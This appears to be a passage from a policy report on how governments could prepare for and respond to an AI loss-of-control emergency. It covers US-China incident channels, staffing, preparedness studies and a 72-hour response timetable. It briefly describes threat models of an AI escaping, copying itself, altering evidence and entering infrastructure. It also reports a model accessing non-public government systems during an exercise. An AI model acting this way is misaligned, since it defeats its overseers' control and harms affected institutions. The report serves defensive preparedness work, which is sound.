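| AI incident channel | No announced use by mid-November | No published staff or threshold |
| Leaders' meetings | Three in 2026 by November, with AI on the agenda | Weeks or months apart |

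Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* is the source for the history of the two older channels. Bessent kept chip export controls out of the September talks, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Five days later, President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to create the dialogue and the incident channel. The White House called them "Super Intelligence" arrangements, while China's State Council used "AI" in an otherwise almost identical text; *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two governments also promised faster work on military crisis communications.

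The September agreement seems to have settled little beyond the channel's existence. A week later, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) still described the system as something the United States would propose. By 17 November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents would count or what either side should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026).

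Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI. They discussed superintelligence without going into what it meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, according to Bessent, the leaders agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This could make a hasty counterattack less likely, but it would not restrain an escaped system, which neither government would control. The leaders were due to meet next in Miami in mid-December, and they could use that meeting to name the people who will answer the incident channel.

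A warning can also fail if the government that receives it doesn't pass it to the people who need it. In January 1995, Norway told Russia in advance about a scientific rocket launch, but the notice never reached the Russian radar crews, who thought the rocket might be an American missile. Officers brought President Boris Yeltsin the briefcase used to authorise a nuclear strike before they realised that the rocket was harmless. An AI warning that got no further than a foreign ministry's night desk could cause a similar scare.

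Elmgren and Koh therefore propose a direct channel between American and Chinese technical staff. The State Department could lead for the United States, with help from CAISI. China's foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates AI and is close to the senior leadership. Both sides would use the channel for routine exchanges, so that it was already working when an emergency came. They would share facts about an incident and leave accusations and intelligence to other channels. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren also propose joint reviews after incidents, partly modelled on an existing agreement under which the two militaries discuss encounters at sea.

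Elmgren and Koh define an incident as a discrete event that endangers life or property and needs an urgent, large-scale response. An escape would fit, but automated research that slipped beyond human supervision over several months probably would not. The two governments would therefore need to discuss that danger in the regular dialogue, well before it became an emergency.

China has often cut contact to show displeasure, so it might also suspend this channel or demand concessions for using it. Elmgren and Koh think the best protection is for both governments to believe they benefit about equally from it. There was a modest sign of this in November, when the leaders met in Shenzhen even though the United States had tightened its chip restrictions three days earlier. But a crisis over Taiwan would be a much harder test, so officials should have a second route ready, such as a call between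 the two countries' leading AI scientists.

### What Chinese officials say about loss of control

At the Shenzhen summit, Xi urged Washington to work with Beijing on AI's security risks and on keeping people in charge of it, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI. Xi had said in Washington in September that AI must develop under human control.

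A November essay in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. On 3 November, China's economic planning agency had promised faster AI legislation and safety standards that apply throughout an AI system's life. The country's 2025 emergency response plan already listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, according to Elmgren and Koh.

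These texts suggest that Chinese officials would take a warning about an escape seriously. They are weaker evidence that China would slow its own developers, because a country that is behind gains from persuading the country in the lead to be careful. China also wants influence over global rules. By July, 29 countries had signed the agreement to establish China's proposed World AI Cooperation Organization. American officials could test China's intentions with little effort by proposing a joint drill of the incident channel.

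### Agreements written before a crisis

Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, wants governments to prepare such contacts now, along with treaties they could sign quickly. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) argues that binding international rules are close to impossible in normal times, because the United States has no incentive to constrain its companies by treaty and China can't accept inspections that give outsiders access to model weights. A crisis might briefly remove these obstacles, but governments with nothing ready could waste the opportunity.

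Drawing largely on three crises, Wilkinson and colleagues propose "off-the-shelf" treaties that would settle the main duties and technical language in advance. Officials could then add or remove sections to suit the crisis. Governments would also agree on "red lines" that would trigger specific procedures if crossed, and would set up private channels between officials and between technical experts.

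The 2008 financial crisis is their best evidence for preparation. Governments could coordinate quickly because central banks, finance ministries and the G20 already existed, every major economy was losing money, and officials understood how bank failures spread. But the crisis supports preparing institutions and contacts more than preparing treaties, because regulators didn't finish Basel III, the main new international rules on bank capital, until two years after the crash.

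In May 2017, WannaCry, a program that locked computers and demanded a ransom, infected more than 200,000 machines in 100 countries within a day. It cost Britain's health service £92 million. Companies and officials shared information informally, and an independent researcher stopped the spread that evening by buying a domain name. Britain later improved its arrangements for cyber emergencies, but Wilkinson and colleagues concede that the attack led to little international governance. The case is evidence that contacts between experts are useful, but it provides little evidence about treaties. The attack also ended quickly because the program had a weakness that a superintelligence would be unlikely to share.

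COVID-19 showed that governments can have a treaty ready and still fail to respond jointly. The International Health Regulations, which bind almost every country, already required governments to report a possible international health emergency within 24 hours of assessing it. But the World Health Organization could not enforce anything, governments blamed one another, and countries competed for vaccines.

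Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that cooperation is most likely when a crisis harms the major powers equally, has a clear cause and leaves nobody obvious to blame. An AI's escape from an American developer would probably fail to meet at least the last condition, because China could blame the United States and American officials might suspect Chinese interference. By these criteria, such an escape could resemble COVID-19 more than the financial crisis.

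Two of their other examples are better evidence for preparing texts in advance. American negotiators had drafted limits on hydrofluorocarbons, a group of powerful greenhouse gases, years before governments agreed to them in 2016. After Chernobyl, governments took only five months to adopt a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had published guidelines on this the year before. Both texts were narrow, which suggests starting with a short agreement on what to report, to whom and how fast. That would be much easier to finish than a treaty limiting superintelligence.

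### What countries without a leading developer can do

Most governments could not stop a superintelligence emergency at its source or judge it from their own evidence. On 26 March 2025, Canada's Privy Council Office and the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank, brought together about 30 officials, researchers and industry representatives in Ottawa to examine Canada's position. The participants considered five possible futures for 2030, which Cass-Beggs and da Mota describe.

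| Future | Main danger | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| AI stalls near its current level | Misuse | Wider adoption and stronger cyberdefences |
| Advanced AI, short of human level | Economic disruption, and people gradually losing influence over decisions | Coordinated regulation |
| Two or more controllable superintelligences | Extremely fast wars | International cooperation to prevent conflict |
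| One controllable superintelligence | Global tyranny | International cooperation to make it serve humanity |
| An uncontrollable superintelligence | Human extinction | International cooperation to stop anyone building it |

The response to each of the last three depends heavily on the United States and China. If they won't cooperate, Cass-Beggs and da Mota advise other governments to lay the foundations for agreements that the two countries could join later. This is sensible, but it would not help a prime minister who had just learned of an escape.

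A country that hosts data centres has more immediate power. It can require operators to report serious incidents to local officials as well as to Washington, and to maintain a shutdown method that those officials can use. It should set these requirements before it approves a new site, while the company still needs its permission and electricity.

Other countries can protect their own networks and collect their own evidence. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service that publishes health insurance statistics. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes. A government with good logs could check such a statement itself. Governments that pooled their logs might also recognise an escaped system before its developer did.

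Other governments should ask to be on the list of countries that receive a warning. China's new organisation and Pax Silica, an American-led group of 24 signatories concerned with supply chains, give smaller countries contacts with China or the United States. Neither group is mainly for handling emergencies, and a government that relied on only one might hear only one account of what had happened.

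A neutral country could carry messages if the United States and China stopped answering each other. Switzerland did this for the United States and Iran in January 2020, after an American strike killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani. The emergency might also start in a smaller country. In a scenario from a Lawfare article, China learns that an AI system at a laboratory in a third country is accumulating money on the world's stock markets and trying to enter critical infrastructure, and calls the United States. The two countries would also need to reach the third country's government immediately, because its officials would have the legal authority to enter the laboratory.

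## Staff, plans and exercises needed in advance

Officials can finish the first day's work on time only if they hired the staff and drafted the documents months earlier. Most of this preparation costs little compared with a week's halt in frontier training. As far as public records show, neither the United States nor Britain had done much of it by December 2026.

### The parts of a rapid response

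| Part | What it does | What fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Duty officer who understands AI | Answers at any hour, judges the report and can wake the leader's staff | A generalist files the report as an ordinary hacking case |
| Staffed hotline | Gives developers, their employees and victims one number to call | A worried engineer calls the wrong agency and gives up |
| Cleared specialists | Read secret intelligence alongside the model's logs | The people who can see the intelligence can't interpret the logs |
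| Secure computing | Holds copied logs and testing tools where the model can't reach them | Investigators rely on the developer's machines, where the model might alter the evidence |
| Named lead agency | Assigns the work and keeps one list of confirmed facts | Each agency assumes that another has asked for the shutdown |
| Drafted orders | Leave blanks for the company, the model and the conditions for lifting the order | Lawyers write an overly broad order overnight |
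| Deputy for each decision-maker | Can sign if the first person is ill, asleep or travelling | One unanswered telephone delays everyone |

Staffing one desk around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week, which requires five or six people to allow for leave, illness and training. If each cost $300,000 a year, six would cost $1.8 million a year.

Naming a deputy for each decision-maker costs almost nothing, since deputies already have other jobs. If a response needs six people to agree, and each answers within an hour 90% of the time, all six will answer within the hour only 53% of the time (0.9⁶). If each has an equally reachable deputy, the figure rises to 94%. The gain is smaller if a minister and their deputy are on the same aeroplane, so officials should keep them apart.

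Specialists take longest to arrange, because a top-secret clearance usually takes months. President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026) ordered agencies to start building an "AI National Security Strategic Reserve" of outside experts, but they only had to "initiate efforts" by 3 October. It also asked for a plan for high-security computing centres and an AI test range, if Congress provides the money. A test range would be useful for practice and for studying older models.

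### Who could do this work now

| | CAISI (US) | AISI (UK) | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Tests models and develops standards | Tests models and researches their risks | Enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models |
| Staff | No permanent director | More than 100 technical staff | More than 125 |
| Annual budget | $10 million | About $80 million | Part of the European Commission's budget |
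| Access to models | Voluntary | Voluntary | Can demand access to models on the EU market |
| Public role in a crisis | None assigned | None assigned | Receives reports of serious incidents |

The British and EU staff figures come from the two bodies' own published descriptions and may be out of date. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts the budget of the American CAISI at about an eighth of that of the British AISI. A duty desk of six would take 18% of CAISI's budget.

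CAISI has also had trouble keeping a leader. In April 2026, the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and Arvind Raman, who runs CAISI's parent institute, became acting head, according to Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*. By November, the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and had stopped publishing its test results.

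Two former officials told the Associated Press that a White House office had recently asked CAISI's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that political appointees could soften the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring it more attention and money. A direct route to the White House would help in an emergency, because an alarming result would not have to go through the Commerce Department's leadership first. But an informal route is unreliable, because nobody is obliged to pass results on. Congress could create a formal one. In June, a House committee advanced a bill to put CAISI into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

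CAISI's access to models depends on agreements with their developers. Early agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI covered major new models before and after release, but the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that they did not include every frontier company.

Jay Clayton leads the White House's work on AI through the Super Intelligence Force. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Carter adds that Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are members. The force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to DiMolfetta's *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (2026). If the 120 days run from Trump's announcement, the report is due around 1 February 2027.

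Clayton is a sensible person to warn, because the intelligence agencies work through the night and their staff have clearances. But other parts of the government have much of the practical responsibility. The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered", and the Commerce Department controls CAISI and the export letters. The White House's June order behind the voluntary reviews, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, put the Treasury in charge of setting up a clearinghouse for software weaknesses that AI finds. A chief executive with a warning to give at midnight could reasonably call Clayton, the science adviser, the NSA, the Commerce Secretary or CISA, the Department of Homeland Security's cyber agency.

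The public text of the June memorandum doesn't settle whom to call. It defines "AI incident response" as preparing for and recovering from "performance degradation or data loss or spillage", including malfunctions and attacks. But it never uses the term again, so it doesn't give any agency the job, though a classified annex might. The definition is also too narrow. A superintelligence that copied itself to outside computers might be performing extremely well, and a lawyer could argue that nothing had degraded.

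British ministers have been similarly vague. In February 2026, a member of Parliament asked the Cabinet Office whether the next National Risk Register, the government's public list of possible emergencies, would include AI loss of control. The minister, Dan Jarvis, did not say, but replied that the 2025 edition treats AI as a "chronic" risk and that the science and technology ministry's own AI register includes loss-of-control scenarios, according to the copy of the exchange on the website Parallel Parliament (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Parallel Parliament also records a question about what mechanisms coordinate preparation across government. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, cited AISI's research and a fund of up to £27 million for work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). He did not name a committee, plan or official for coordinating that preparation.

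Calling AI a chronic risk matters in practice because chronic risks build up over years, whereas an AI escape could require ministers to meet the same night. The classified assessment behind the register also leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or have a likelihood below one in 100,000 a year. Even a sceptical forecast puts AI well above that minimum likelihood. Ege Erdil gives a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, or roughly 10% a year. If only one such explosion in a thousand caused a national emergency, the annual risk would be one in 10,000, ten times the minimum.

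### What the preparedness studies found

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines how the US government could detect and respond to three scenarios. In the first, a company automates its research and loses control of the resulting AI. In the second, a foreign power steals the weights of a powerful model. In the third, users bypass the safeguards on a freely available model to develop biological weapons. When the first scenario begins, AI has already sped up one company's research by a factor of two to three. That seemed distant in 2024 but is close to METR's October 2026 estimate for Anthropic. Employees in this scenario are alarmed but do not know which official to call.

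Judging by public information, the US government had started on some of the study's ten recommendations by December 2026 but had not fully carried out any.

| Recommendation | Progress by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Interview developers' staff regularly | No known federal programme |
| Staff a hotline with AI specialists | No known federal hotline, though California has a reporting portal |
| Put auditors inside companies | Anthropic plans to admit some, and a draft bill would require government evaluators |
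| Create an AI emergency unit | None, unless the Super Intelligence Force takes on the role |
| Improve officials' expertise | Begun, with a training curriculum and the expert reserve |
| Write plans with clear triggers | A playbook for AI-related cyber incidents, but no public plan for loss of control |
| Hold regular drills | Occasional exercises |
| Protect model weights | Begun, through security partnerships with willing companies |
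| Clarify which agency does what | Still unclear |
| Coordinate with other countries | Begun, with the AI incident channel to China |

The government has also lost the developers' reports it received under President Biden's executive order, which Trump revoked. Wasil and colleagues had counted on those reports in their study. Their scenarios help identify such gaps but can't be used to rank them, because the researchers chose which threats to examine.

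RAND's main study of loss of control, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), found no consensus on the best warning signs and no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response. It also warned that firewalls and malware detection might not contain a system that had gained control of significant resources before anyone noticed. It recommended a shared definition of loss of control, regular escalation training at AI companies, and protected channels for their employees to contact officials. A year later, the Hugging Face break-in supported the finding about thresholds, because nothing obliged OpenAI's responders to treat their early alerts as an emergency.

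In Britain, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience warned in September 2025, in Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, that safeguards depend heavily on companies' voluntary commitments. It addressed the problem again on 3 February 2026 in *How the UK Government can govern the risk of loss of control*. The questions to ministers came 17 days later, and the answers suggest that the government had not yet put anyone in charge of coordination.

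These studies start from particular dangers, whereas Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, start from what a government must be able to do. They criticise planning for the most likely event because even that event rarely happens as predicted. Influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not allow for a virus like Covid-19, which people without symptoms could spread.

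Their method has three steps. First, they collect scenarios in four classes: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks using AI, and cyberattacks using AI. To avoid choosing only familiar stories, they look for one scenario in each class for each of the eight combinations of three either-or features, such as whether somebody intended the harm. They then judge whether each government capability would apply, whether officials could use it in time, whether anything could replace it, how well it would work and what harm it might do. Finally, they rank the capabilities under different strategies, such as preparing only for the worst cases.

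In the pilot, the researchers themselves rated 13 of 65 capabilities, with at most two raters for each. Most of the 13 would be ready in time only if the government had prepared them in advance. Existing institutions could cover part of the response to biological attacks and cyberattacks but much less of the response to loss of control. Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 capabilities, with no substitute for any of them. If each of the 12 had a 95% chance of working, independently of the others, the whole response would have a 54% chance of working. Planners should therefore improve the weakest capability first.

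Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most strategies. But when Mengesha and colleagues counted only capabilities that would stop the crisis outright, mobilising institutions qualified in just 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing AI systems already in use. These percentages could change considerably with more raters, but they are still a reason not to rely mostly on meetings.

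*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), the broadest comparison between countries, graded 24 of them on 22 indicators, using public information up to 31 August 2026. The World Internet Conference, an organisation based in China, produced it with researchers in several countries.

| Capability | Countries with "relatively stable" arrangements |
|---|---|
| Detecting and monitoring risks | About two-thirds |
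| Responding to incidents and recovering | About 40% |
| Notifying other countries and holding joint exercises | Fewer than 30% |
| Reporting incidents and near misses | About a quarter |
| Limiting what AI systems can do once in use | About a fifth |

On these figures, about 16 of the governments can watch for danger, but only about ten have a stable way to respond. The true numbers could be higher, because a secret plan would earn no credit, or lower, because a published plan might earn credit even if nobody had tried it. The study also leaves out military uses, and its contributors include AI companies such as Alibaba and Baidu. It is better evidence about which kinds of preparation governments neglect than about how any one country would perform. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an agenda for safety research, likewise notes gaps in putting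 incident response into practice and predicts some incidents even with safeguards in place.

### A timetable for the first 72 hours

Wasil and colleagues propose using the first 48 hours to halt the dangerous system's development, secure its weights and bring AI and national security experts together. The proposed timetable below, for the United States, adds the checks and conversations that would accompany those steps. "**No**" marks work that no institution could carry out in December 2026.

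| Hours | Task | Owner | Product | Possible now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Take the call, save the evidence and ask the developer to limit the model's connections | Duty officer | A page of confirmed facts and a written request to the developer | Partly. Staff would answer, but perhaps nobody who understands AI |
| 1–3 | Decide which kind of emergency it is | Lead agency | The likeliest explanations, with a probability for each | **No.** No agency has clear responsibility |
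| 1–3 | After an escape, warn allies, countries with affected data centres, and China | State Department | Signs of the system that engineers can look for | Partly. The China channel has no published staff |
| 3–6 | Brief the president | National Security Council staff | Answers to the eight briefing questions | Yes |
| 6–24 | Inspect the developer and question its rivals separately | CAISI and the Justice Department | A list of running copies, and of points on which the companies disagree | **No**, at several companies at once |
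| 12–36 | Repeat the most alarming tests | CAISI and the NSA | Two or three results, with error rates | Partly, if the developer agrees |
| 24–36 | Send each company its request or order | White House and Commerce Department lawyers | One page per company, including how the measure ends | **No**, for an order to stop internal use. Yes, for requests and export controls |
| 36–48 | Meet the chief executives | President | A separate written answer from each company | Yes |
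| 48–72 | Confirm that every company has complied | Lead agency | A daily report on each company | **No.** Nobody has enough inspectors |
| 72 | Review the response | Deputies who have slept | A decision to extend, narrow or end each measure | Yes |

The inspections need the most people. If five companies each have two important sites, and each site needs two inspectors on each of three daily shifts, the government would need 60 inspectors, plus more to cover days off. At $300,000 per person, CAISI's whole budget would pay for 33 people, with nothing left for computers. Officials could borrow cyber specialists from the NSA and the national laboratories, but would need to choose and train them beforehand.

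The order and pace of the tasks should depend on the emergency. If an AI has escaped, the president may need to approve a shutdown in the second hour, before the full briefing is ready. If research is slowly moving beyond human supervision, the same tasks could take two weeks and produce better evidence. The duty officer should therefore have a short version of the timetable for each of the five emergencies.

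### A new unit or existing bodies

Wasil and colleagues want a dedicated unit that would forecast dangerous capabilities, coordinate departments and alert the president's security advisers. The argument for a new unit is that existing bodies tend to treat new emergencies like the ones they already know. A cyber agency usually aims to repair a system and get it running again, which could be the wrong response to an AI system that is trying to escape. In their pilot, Mengesha and colleagues also found that existing institutions were least ready for loss of control and concentration of power.

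A new unit would start without legal powers, secure rooms or relationships with the people it would need to call. Its specialists might leave after years of waiting for an emergency, and ministers might cut its budget if it had never been needed. Small bodies can also be fragile, as CAISI was when it had three leaders in one year. By contrast, CISA already has a round-the-clock operations centre and contacts across the power, water and telephone industries. In Britain, ministers already manage emergencies through COBR, the Cabinet Office's crisis committee, and AISI could send its experts there.

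Existing bodies can also test whether they are ready. Mengesha and colleagues report that Britain's 2026 National Capabilities Assessment covered all 23 of the government's emergency response capabilities, and that reviewers deliberately challenged its findings for the first time. Adding an AI escape to the next assessment would be much quicker than creating a department.

The best choice is probably a permanent AI team of 20 to 30 people inside an existing operations centre, with its own budget and the right to contact the leader's office without anyone's approval. Between emergencies, the team could investigate smaller incidents, of which there were many in 2026, and keep the contact lists and draft orders up to date. The host agency would supply the building, the lawyers and the links to infrastructure companies. A written rule should let the team send its technical assessment to the leader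 unedited. An agency that disagreed could attach its own note instead of changing the assessment.

A separate agency would make more sense if Congress passed one of the pending bills, because somebody would then have to inspect companies and enforce orders every day. Even then, the night desk could stay where it is. A country with no frontier developer may find a whole team too expensive. It could instead train a few people in its national cyber agency and share a duty desk with its neighbours, as long as each government keeps the power to disconnect its own networks.

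### How to judge an exercise

Exercises can reveal gaps in a plan that looks complete. In June 2024, CISA ran the first joint US government and industry exercise on a cyberattack involving an AI system, at Microsoft's offices in Virginia. More than 50 specialists, including staff from OpenAI, Nvidia, Amazon and Palantir, took part in the four-hour exercise, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation*. CISA said the exercise helped it work out whom to call at each company, and that the lessons would go into a playbook, which it published in January 2025.

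Finding the right contacts is a concrete result of an exercise, because someone can check it by calling them. Organisers more often report attendance and how valuable participants found the discussion, but neither measures whether the government is better prepared. Better measures are the decisions that changed because of the exercise and the gaps officials closed afterwards.

Officials can check whether an exercise changed participants' decisions by asking each of them, before the exercise and again a month later, what they would do in a given case and what evidence would change their mind. If an official who would have waited for certainty now says that a 10% chance of a model escaping justifies cutting its connections, the exercise may have had an effect. The new answer may not be better, so people who did not take part should judge both answers without knowing which came first.

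Organisers could also test a particular tool, such as drafted orders. Eight groups could play the same scenario, with four chosen at random to receive the drafts. If all four finish a lawful order within two hours and none of the other groups does, the probability of that split would be 1 in 70 if the drafts made no difference. RAND has run more than 50 AI crisis exercises, so eight is a realistic number.

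Someone has to keep a list of gaps until they are closed, with an owner, a deadline and a repeat test for each, and the leader's office should see it every quarter. Otherwise, gaps can stay open for years, as they did after Britain's Exercise Cygnus. In October 2016, about 950 people rehearsed an influenza pandemic over three days and identified 22 lessons. When Covid-19 arrived more than three years later, the government had finished work on fewer than half of them.

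An exercise programme also needs varied scenarios. Mengesha and colleagues note that 12 of the 15 national planning scenarios that the US government once used involved terrorism, which skewed the list of capabilities that officials prepared. An AI programme that always rehearsed an AI's escape would neglect theft and runaway research. The programme should also include false alarms, or officials will learn that they should always act.

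Some tests should involve several countries. According to the World Internet Conference, the World Health Organization ran an exercise called Polaris II in April 2026, in which several countries practised sharing information and mobilising staff for a disease outbreak. Governments could test an AI warning the same way, by sending a harmless list of network addresses and timing how long it takes to reach each country's engineers.

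The simplest exercise is for a duty officer to telephone everyone on the emergency contact list, unannounced, at three in the morning. The officer records who answers and asks each person to open the draft order they would have to sign. This would take about an hour and could reveal wrong numbers, missing deputies or forgotten passwords in time to fix them before a real emergency.
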